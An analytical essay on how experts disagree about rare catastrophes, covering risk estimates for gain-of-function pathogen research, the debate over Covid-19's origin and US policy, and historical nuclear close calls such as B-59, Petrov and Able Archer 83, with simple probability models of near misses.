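Experts who argue about gain-of-function research have had only a handful of infected laboratory workers from which to estimate the chance of an accidental pandemic, whereas specialists on Covid-19 transmission had thousands of outbreaks to study. Two critics of gain-of-function research published an estimate in December 2014, and a virologist who does such work published another six weeks later. Both estimates started from the same American accident records, but they differ by a factor of about 40 million.

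### What the term covers

In its widest sense, gain of function means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Researchers make such changes to get more vaccine out of a virus, or to let a human virus infect laboratory animals so they can study the disease. The dispute concerns a small part of this work. The two critics behind the first estimate are Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who works on health security. Their paper *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) uses a narrower term, "potential pandemic pathogens", for new microbes that would probably make people seriously ill and probably spread well between them. They think "gain of function" can mislead because it also covers research unrelated to pandemics.

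How much research a rule would stop depends on how it defines gain-of-function. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, reports that supporters of restrictions accused their opponents of stretching the term to weaken support for any limits. But the boundary is hard to draw because virologists often cannot predict how a genetic change will affect a virus, so a rule against dangerous results requires them to guess the results in advance.

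The definition also affects whether people count past experiments as gain-of-function research. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, who directed the infectious-disease institute at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the Senate that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told a House committee that it had, in the generic sense of the term. They were talking about the same experiments, but Fauci was using the narrow definition in the government's rules.

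### The ferret studies

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as substitutes for people. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person, and some experts doubted that it was a major pandemic threat. Supporters of the experiments saw them as a warning that it could become one, but the warning had little effect. According to Lipsitch and Inglesby, the virologist Peter Palese, one of the doubters, pointed out afterwards that ferrets are an imperfect guide to humans, and official preparations for H5N1 did not noticeably change.

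Other experts were more worried about the altered virus than the natural one. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended publishing the papers without key details. The next month, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it only after a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

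In March 2012 the board examined revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier's revision made clear that the virus spread less readily than seasonal flu and had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members also thought the findings might help surveillance teams recognise dangerous strains in nature. The new information changed most members' minds about publication but did not settle whether further experiments should be done.

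### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 CDC staff sent anthrax bacteria they believed were dead to laboratories with weaker protection, and dozens of workers may have been exposed. Weeks later the CDC disclosed that it had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and in December another CDC error may have exposed a technician to Ebola. Nobody fell ill in any of these incidents.

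The two camps accepted the incidents as real and drew opposite conclusions. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of critics that included Lipsitch, issued a statement citing them. ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen* quotes the statement's warning that incidents with regulated pathogens had been happening "on average over twice a week". The group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective assessment of the risks. Two weeks later Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, declared that such research could be done safely and was necessary for medicine. Its members thought well-run laboratories gave better protection than limits on experiments.

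Rozell reports that Fouchier considered the CDC's errors irrelevant because they caused no infections, involved no engineered bird flu and did not happen in a laboratory with extra protection like his own. Critics replied that his safety case depended on people following procedures, and that the errors showed people at a leading institution failing to do so. A near miss at the CDC can therefore have a high likelihood ratio for a critic and a ratio close to 1 for Fouchier, depending on whether they assume different laboratories fail in similar ways.

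The government acted without waiting for the experts to agree. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH identified 18 projects that might qualify. The pause was to last while the NSABB and the National Academies advised on a new policy.

### Two calculations from the same records

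Lipsitch and Inglesby published their calculation two months into the pause, as an illustration of what a full assessment might contain. They multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths per year = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

They estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from reports to the CDC by laboratories handling the most dangerous microbes. From 2004 to 2010, these recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the chance that an infection would start a pandemic, they used a range of 5% to 60% from models of how influenza spreads. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each laboratory-year.

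To estimate deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in a pandemic, and 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each laboratory-year. The 2 million figure seems to be a slip, because their inputs give about 17 million, which is also roughly the number needed to get 2,000 expected deaths.

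When Lipsitch presented these figures at a symposium that December, Fouchier replied, according to Rozell, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". A month later he published his own in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier 2015). He pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, then lowered the risk estimate step by step to account for the safeguards in his laboratory. His figures are per worker, so the table converts them to laboratory-years using the ten people who had access to the laboratory. The last column shows how much each of his choices lowers the estimate.

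| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections counted in the CDC records | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 4 times |
| People with access to the laboratory | About 34 (average) | 10 | 3.4 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed at least 10 times safer | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | No adjustment | 65% effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 times |
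| **Chance of an infection per year** | **1 in 500** | **1 in 1 million** | **2,000 times** |
| Chance that an infection spreads, before safeguards | 5–60% | 5–60% | None |
| Treated, vaccinated staff give off less virus | No adjustment | Assumed | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | One contact instead of 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Assumed | 2 times |
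| **Chance of an infection that spreads, per year** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | **40 million times** |

Fouchier concluded that a worker would catch and pass on an infection far less than once in 33 billion years, and noted that the Earth is only 5 billion years old. Rozell describes this as the interval between pandemics, but most of those infections might die out, so the gap between the two estimates is wider than the table shows. Combining Fouchier's highest probability with his critics' worst case of 1.4 billion deaths gives an expected toll of about one death every 24 years, compared with the critics' figure of 1.4 million deaths a year.

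Very little of this difference comes from the accident record. Excluding bacterial infections changes the result only fourfold. Three round numbers, the 10 for better facilities and the two 100s, together change it 100,000-fold. Fouchier admitted that nobody had measured the effect of individual safety measures and that the 10 was his assumption, although he considered it conservative.

### Which figures hold up

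Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) addressed each factor in turn, starting with the absence of viral infections. By a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years this gives 0.15%, not far below their own estimate of 0.2%. Laboratory workers in China, Singapore, Russia and elsewhere had also caught viruses in high-containment facilities, and many infections go unreported.

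They objected that Fouchier had counted some safeguards twice. Many of the workers in the CDC records had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflects that protection. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Even this reduction would require that someone notice the infection and that the drugs work against the altered strain.

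Their most damaging objection is that multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if each safeguard still works when the others have failed. In the three CDC incidents, staff carried or sent material out of containment because they thought it was harmless. Nobody quarantines or treats workers who don't know they have handled a dangerous virus, so one mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. Rozell cites a model in which 5% to 15% of escapes would go undetected. If drugs and quarantine fail in just 5% of cases, Fouchier's final estimate rises about 500-fold.

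That correction alone would still leave Fouchier's figure about 80,000 times lower than his critics'. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Ord and colleagues, Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that when an estimate is this small, the chance of a serious error in the calculation may be far greater than the estimated risk. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's model was badly wrong, and the true risk in that case were 1 in 10,000 a year, that possibility alone would contribute a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, thousands of times his estimate.

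Fouchier was right, however, that an average for American laboratories poorly describes one like his, with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff. His critics agreed that an assessment should give some credit for these measures and left impartial assessors to decide how much. They also conceded that their own figures might be too high. The estimate based on recorded infections is still more trustworthy than one based on assumed factors.

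The camps also disagreed about the benefits, and Fouchier's argument about risk weakened his case for them. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly in people, which lowers the risk, but the experiments were supposed to show which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a hypothetical case in which only one altered strain in four is dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter, which they still consider very high, and health officials who relied on the results would pursue the wrong strain three times out of four. Fouchier answered that researchers can learn basic biology from an animal without assuming that every result applies to humans. This is a fair defence of the experiments as science, but it gives weaker support for using them in surveillance.

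### Whether the official assessment moved anyone

In 2015 NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to produce the assessment that both camps had been waiting for. Rozell predicted in July that it would not produce a consensus, because the camps disagreed about what counted as evidence and how to value knowledge. For example, critics argued that the research had little practical use because scientists could not yet predict a virus's behaviour from its genes, while supporters thought this ignorance was the reason to do the research.

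*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises a study in which Rocco Casagrande's team at Gryphon modelled how an accident could lead to a local outbreak and then a pandemic. The team mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the absolute risk. They found that few accidents would lead to an outbreak and fewer still to a pandemic, and that only an influenza virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would be riskier than any known natural strain. They could not say whether the viruses in the ferret studies had come near that level, because nobody can tell from spread between ferrets how a virus would spread in a city.

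Members of both camps discussed the results before the board in January 2016, according to its minutes (NSABB 2016). Inglesby rejected the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, as a benchmark for acceptable risk, and thought the assessment of benefits mainly reflected the opinions of people who did the research. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman objected that the study assumed American safety standards everywhere. Fouchier complained that it ignored the extra safeguards in laboratories like his, and Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist, thought it understated the danger of not doing the research. Casagrande said the estimates of absolute risk were the weakest part of the work and should not be the basis of policy.

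Nobody on the panel reported changing their mind. More time might have helped a little, since Lynn Klotz, another critic, had complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that reviewers had less than a month to study a thousand pages. But in October 2016, Kilianski, Nuzzo and Modjarrad wrote in *Reply to Lipsitch* that there was still no scientific consensus on the value or risks of the research.

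The assessment helped the board more than it helped the camps. The board's working group concluded that only a small subset of experiments needed extra review, which narrowed the dispute. The camps also agreed to some extent on what to do. At the 2014 symposium, Kawaoka had accepted that researchers could answer some questions with safer methods, such as using weaker viruses or making changes that remove one of a virus's abilities. Rozell considered this the most promising compromise, because the camps would not have to agree on the probability of an escape if the virus could not start a pandemic.

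### The origin of Covid-19

If Covid-19 came from a laboratory, the accident record includes the kind of accident that Lipsitch and Inglesby feared, one that killed millions of people. Experts have not been able to establish whether the virus came from a laboratory. Wuhan had both markets that sold live wild animals and an institute that studied bat coronaviruses.

The case for a market origin rests largely on location. Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 of the patients who fell ill in December 2019 and found them unusually close to the Huanan market, even when the patients had no known link to it. Sellers there had kept raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Critics reply that doctors initially looked for cases around the market, and that an infected person could have brought the virus into a crowded building. Worobey's team argued that the clustering was too strong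 for biased searching to explain.

Genetic evidence from the market has been less decisive. Swabs from some stalls contained both the virus and raccoon dog DNA, as one would expect if the animals had been infected. But Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, found that samples with more raccoon dog genetic material did not contain more viral material. The amount of viral material correlated best with material from several kinds of fish, which do not catch the virus. Infected people had probably spread the virus around the building by January 2020, when investigators took the swabs, and the raccoon dogs were gone before anyone could test them.

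Jonathan Pekar and colleagues argued that two early lineages of the virus had entered humans separately, which would be more likely at a market than after a laboratory accident. They first calculated that the data favoured two introductions over one by about 60 to 1. After critics found errors in the team's code, the ratio fell to about 4 to 1.

Supporters of a laboratory origin point out that the closest known wild relatives of SARS-CoV-2 live in bats more than 1,000 kilometres from Wuhan, while the Wuhan Institute of Virology had collected many related viruses. In 2018 the institute was a partner in an American grant proposal to give bat coronaviruses the kind of feature that helps SARS-CoV-2 enter human cells. The virus's close relatives lack this feature, though more distant coronaviruses have evolved it naturally. The US defence agency that received the proposal turned it down, and no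 evidence has emerged that anyone did the work or that the institute had SARS-CoV-2 or a close enough ancestor before the outbreak.

Each camp can therefore calculate a high likelihood ratio from geography. Supporters of a laboratory origin argue that a natural outbreak could have begun in many cities, yet this one appeared near the institute. Those who favour an animal origin note that the first cases clustered around the market, when a laboratory outbreak could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander compared six people's attempts to combine all the evidence into a single ratio, which were connected with a public debate for a $100,000 stake. Their answers spanned 23 orders of magnitude, or about seven without the most extreme. Both judges decided for the market, but the losing side, a company that sells probabilistic analysis, did not accept their conclusion.

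Experts, on average, lean the same way as the judges. Gary Ackerman and colleagues surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists from 47 countries for a report published in 2024. The average probability they gave was 77% for a natural origin and 21% for a research accident. About one in five gave at least a 50% chance to an origin other than natural spread from animals. US intelligence agencies are divided. In January 2025 the CIA began to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence, after re-analysing old information. Several other agencies still favoured an animal origin, also with low confidence.

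A May 2025 study of bat virus genomes supported part of the market case. It found that the ancestors of SARS-CoV-2 had circulated in or near northern Laos and south-west China only a few years before the pandemic, too recently for bats to have carried them to Wuhan. The researchers concluded that traders had probably transported infected animals. But a scientist returning from a field trip could also have carried the virus that distance, so the finding does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

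In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale or records of work and safety at the Wuhan laboratories. The group's 27 members were not unanimous, and one resigned that week while three others asked for their names to be removed from the report. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, still described experts as divided in September 2026.

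Unlike the scientists who studied the ozone hole, these experts cannot themselves collect the evidence that would distinguish between their explanations. The most useful evidence would be laboratory records and samples from traded animals, either of which may no longer exist. Even proof of a laboratory origin would not settle the argument about gain-of-function research, because a worker could have caught an unaltered virus while collecting or growing it.

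### From extra review to prohibition

In December 2017 the US government ended the funding pause and introduced special reviews. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the reviews applied to experiments that would enhance a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious disease. This largely followed the NSABB's advice. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch complained that the process lacked transparency and asked the government to publish each review before the work began.

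After another review, the NSABB recommended in 2023 that the rules cover more pathogens and more kinds of experiment. The Biden administration adopted much of this in a policy of May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In April 2025 the White House turned the government's Covid-19 website into a page arguing that the virus came from a laboratory. The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to replace the policy. Agencies then suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

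The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026, long after the order's 120-day deadline. It describes some experiments as so risky that nobody should do them "in any circumstance". According to Clemson University's summary, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the policy withdraws federal money from seven kinds of work, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, undermining vaccines and re-creating extinct pathogens. The rules apply to any pathogen, and also bar funding for mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

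CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who had argued in 2016 against a precautionary approach, told reporters that the policy was meant to frighten scientists away from all infectious-disease research. Lipsitch had campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, but according to Huxiu, he thought the wording was so vague that the policy could prove either too permissive or too strict.

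Expert advice contributed to the earlier policies of 2017 and 2024, which followed recommendations from a board that had heard both camps, even though the camps never agreed on the risk. A change of government better explains the prohibition. No new accident or risk estimate had brought the experts together between May 2024 and May 2025, and the WHO group had not yet reported on the origin of Covid-19. But people who already believed in a laboratory origin now controlled the agencies that fund the research.

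## Nuclear close calls: evidence of danger or evidence of safety

No country has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake. Experts on laboratory accidents could count infected workers, but anyone estimating the risk of accidental nuclear war has to work from events that ended harmlessly. Declassified records and memoirs have established many facts about these events but not how close they came to disaster.

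### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Its batteries ran down and it had to surface. When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower that night, he met searchlights, cannon fire and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead.

According to a reconstruction by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order to prepare the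 torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

The evidence for the order is second-hand, because none of the submariners who reported it had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but his only known public account, from 1997, described an attack only as something a captain might have ordered and did not mention his own part. He was defending the navy against a journalist's story, so his silence is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

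In 2002 the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted the Archive's director as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The later account adds that a stairway was blocked. People who stress Arkhipov's judgement can count the episode as a success for military discipline, while those who stress the stairway will call it luck.

### False alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no missiles.

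Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that officers had noticed anomalies within about a minute and dismissed the warning in less than six. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Brown's memo with a summary saying the incident had "vindicated" the system. Brown said that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way" and that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible.

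Seven months later, NORAD's computers produced three more false alarms. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), on 3 June 1980 they showed first 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines, and bomber crews started their engines. The error recurred on 6 June while staff were looking for its cause. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip, although Brown admitted to Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again. The 1979 repair had not failed, since this was a different fault, but the system was still unreliable. Brown now expected that another malfunction might one day cause a false alert. He relied on "human safeguards", which he said left "no chance" of irretrievable action.

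Accounts disagree even on some basic facts. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had better information, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter.

Accounts also differ on when Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were on their way. By one account, he was a minute from calling the president when another call cancelled the warning. The Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, a White House memo from 6 June 1980, places the 3 June alarm in the early morning, which supports Kimball's date.

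The danger of a false alarm depends partly on what a country plans to do when it receives a warning. In autumn 1979 William Odom, who forwarded Brown's memo, argued against a new option to launch missiles before an attack had landed. The National Security Archive (2019) quotes his view that the warning systems were "just not good enough".

### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false. He later explained that the satellites showed only five missiles, too few for a real first strike, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

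Those who see the event as a narrow escape stress that Petrov said he had not been certain, and that he thought colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. The historian Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), stresses instead that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion immediately, which he thinks commanders in constant fear of attack would not have done. A different duty officer might have passed the alarm on, but senior officers could still have consulted the radars before any launch.

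On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket off the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews, it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with the nuclear commanders, for the first time. Within minutes, the trackers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

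Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied both countries' command systems, took the episode as a serious warning about forces that can launch within minutes. Sceptics answer that a single rocket in peacetime was implausible as an attack and that the tracking worked. They also suspect Yeltsin of dramatising the event, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to want to look in command.

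### Able Archer 83

The most extensive dispute concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983. Every autumn, staff at NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, mostly by sending messages rather than moving troops. That year's exercise took place soon after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and shortly before the United States was due to place new missiles in West Germany. It also used new message formats and simulated a step-by-step rise from normal readiness to general alert.

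Soviet forces reacted more strongly than in earlier years. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, an appendix to an official history, reproduces a 1989 memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe in 1983. During the exercise, he learned that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment. If the order applied to the whole force, it covered at least 108 aircraft. According to a December report, the Soviet 4th Air Army had also made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

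Perroots had told his commander that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise and that there was not enough evidence to raise the American alert level. The commander left it unchanged, and the Soviet units returned to normal within days. Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

### The intelligence board's verdict

American intelligence agencies at first attributed Soviet talk of war mainly to propaganda. In two estimates in 1984, they said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Perroots disagreed, and the memo he circulated as he retired prompted the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, to reopen the question. The board read hundreds of documents, interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, and reported in February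 1990.

The report remained secret until *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published it. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviet Union, and concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". It cited more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and a week in which the Soviet air force grounded almost all aircraft except those on intelligence flights.

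The board also criticised the analysts' method, saying that they had defended strongly worded conclusions by "explaining away facts inconsistent with them" and had not warned readers what would follow if those conclusions were wrong. This criticism holds whether or not the scare was real. The board admitted that its view of the scare itself relied partly on information the analysts had not had, and that reasonable people could disagree.

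Two CIA officials who commented on Perroots's memo thought it raised no new strategic issues. They noted that the alert involved air units in Poland and East Germany but no other Soviet strategic forces. They wrote that some Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack, but that the measures could also reflect a power struggle in the Kremlin or an attempt to push Washington towards a softer policy. An alert of this kind is fairly likely under any of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

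### The case against a war scare

Much of the popular story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. He described Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack, and an alarming telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November. Miles checked this account against archives in former Warsaw Pact countries, where nobody has found the telegram. RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986.

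East German officers knew the script for Able Archer in advance and wrote that the exercise's nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but at its first two meetings after Able Archer it mainly discussed domestic affairs.

Such minutes would be very surprising if Soviet leaders had recently expected a nuclear attack, so they are strong evidence against the claim that the leadership was preparing to strike first. They are much weaker evidence about officers in East Germany and Poland, who might have misread an American counter-alert whatever the Politburo thought. The evidence that these officers' units were on alert does not depend on Gordievsky either. American agencies intercepted it, and according to Perroots, Gordievsky knew nothing about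 it.

Some of Miles's other points are weaker. He argues that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, exactly when the exercise reached nuclear use, and that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. But elsewhere in the article he gives 7 to 11 November as the period of nuclear use. His sources are also incomplete. The most important Soviet files remain closed, and the historian Vojtech Mastny points out that East German intelligence shredded many papers in 1989 but spared those that made its agents look competent and peace-loving.

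Perroots's memo became public in February 2021 and strengthened both camps' convictions. Kaplan (2021) argued in *Apocalypse Averted* that the new documents showed the superpowers had come closer to war than historians had known. Miles replied within weeks in an article, part of which History News Network published as *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*.

They differed over details such as a missing piece of equipment. One Soviet squadron stationed in East Germany had received permission to leave the jamming pods off its aircraft because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the aircraft were carrying weapons they had never loaded before, and some later readers inferred that these were nuclear. Miles objected that this did not prove the aircraft had live nuclear weapons ready for use. Each step of the inference requires a further assumption that the memo cannot support.

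The State Department deleted the appendix from its history after the courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memo. The National Security Archive (2025) republished the pages, along with a CIA study that says "We do not know" how far the war scare reflected real fear.

The camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. The National Security Archive (2018) argues that the scare was real but accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Miles accepts that some Soviet air and missile units raised their readiness. They still disagree about what would have happened if Perroots had recommended an American alert, and archival records can't resolve that question.

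### Two theories of accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used American records to compare two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that small failures in a complex system combine in ways that no designer foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, with little slack between one step and the next, the failures spread before anyone can intervene. In his view, serious accidents in such systems are rare but inevitable, and extra safeguards can make them more likely by adding complexity.

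High reliability theory grew out of research on organisations with very good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to this theory, organisations can run hazardous technology with almost no accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, let staff on the spot make decisions, and learn from mistakes.

Sagan chose nuclear weapons as a hard test for normal accident theory because the absence of any accidental war seemed to favour its rival. He found many incidents that were little known at the time. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because a satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape.

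In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland. Bombers flew there to monitor a radar station, so that commanders could tell an attack on the station from a broken communications link. This backup created a new danger, because if the aircraft had hit the station, the sudden silence might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better and that officials learned little from false alarms, because they blamed a chip or a tape instead of the system's design. Todd La Porte, one of the high reliability researchers, objected in 1994 that Sagan had tested a caricature. His group had described how certain organisations achieved exceptional safety and never promised that others could do so indefinitely.

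Neither theory predicts how many near misses a country should expect in 50 years, so the record could not help decide between the two theories.

Sagan and Kenneth Waltz extended the argument to other countries in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz argued that even if organisations are unreliable, a false alarm can start a war only if leaders respond by launching, and leaders who know that retaliation would destroy their country have every reason to hold back. Sagan answered that leaders depend on military organisations for information and to carry out their orders, and that these organisations have their own routines and interests.

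Chatham House and Bruno Tertrais have a similar disagreement about the people who stopped the close calls. Both accept that the outcome often depended on individuals. Chatham House treats this as luck, since someone else might have decided otherwise. Tertrais counts careful officers and cautious leaders as part of the system, so he thinks the system worked when they stopped an error. Brown took the same view when he listed human judgement among the safeguards. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how often other people in the same position would have made the same decision, which can't be estimated from one event per officer.

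### How the count decides the answer

A small model shows how much depends on which incidents count. Suppose a fragile system produces 10 near misses on average in a given period and stops each one with probability 0.9. A robust system produces 3 on average and stops each with probability 0.999. If near misses occur independently, the probability of seeing exactly *n* of them and no war is

e^(−m) × m^n / n! × s^n

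where *m* is the average number of near misses and *s* is the probability of stopping each one. The table compares the two systems for three possible counts.

| Near misses counted | Evidence from their number | Evidence from their all being stopped | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 to 1 for fragile | 2.8 to 1 for robust | 54 to 1 for fragile |
| 6 | 1.3 to 1 for fragile | 1.9 to 1 for robust | 1.5 to 1 for robust |
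| 2 | 99 to 1 for robust | 1.2 to 1 for robust | 122 to 1 for robust |

The first row shows both camps' usual arguments. The worried camp points to the number of near misses, and the confident camp to the fact that people stopped all of them. Each is right about which way its evidence points, but the number of near misses is much stronger evidence. Each additional incident counted as real triples the odds that the system is fragile, even though it ended harmlessly.

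The figures are invented, and a long list of incidents would be much less worrying if the model's robust system were instead one that often raised false alarms but almost never let them go further. Brown saw NORAD in roughly this way. But the example shows why historians' arguments about a stairway or a jamming pod matter to the estimate of risk. The dispute is largely about how to classify incidents, and two experts who accept every number in the model will reach opposite conclusions if one counts ten incidents and the other thinks eight of them were never dangerous.

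Official categories do not settle how many nuclear close calls there have been. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2023) notes that the Pentagon recognises 32 "Broken Arrows", its term for the most serious accidents with nuclear weapons, while the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the real number is probably in the hundreds. Most of these accidents involved crashes, fires or lost bombs rather than false warnings, so experts also have to decide whether to count them as near misses to war.

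### The histories that nobody observes

The record also has survivorship bias. A nuclear war might have left nobody to write the history of the near misses before it, so historians can study only a world in which none of them led to nuclear war.

In a hypothetical set of 100 planets, half have the fragile system and half have the robust one. About 18 of the fragile planets and nearly all 50 of the robust ones get through the period without a war. People on all of these planets see the same record of no war, yet more than a quarter of those planets have the fragile system. The record therefore favours the robust system, but only by 2.7 to 1.

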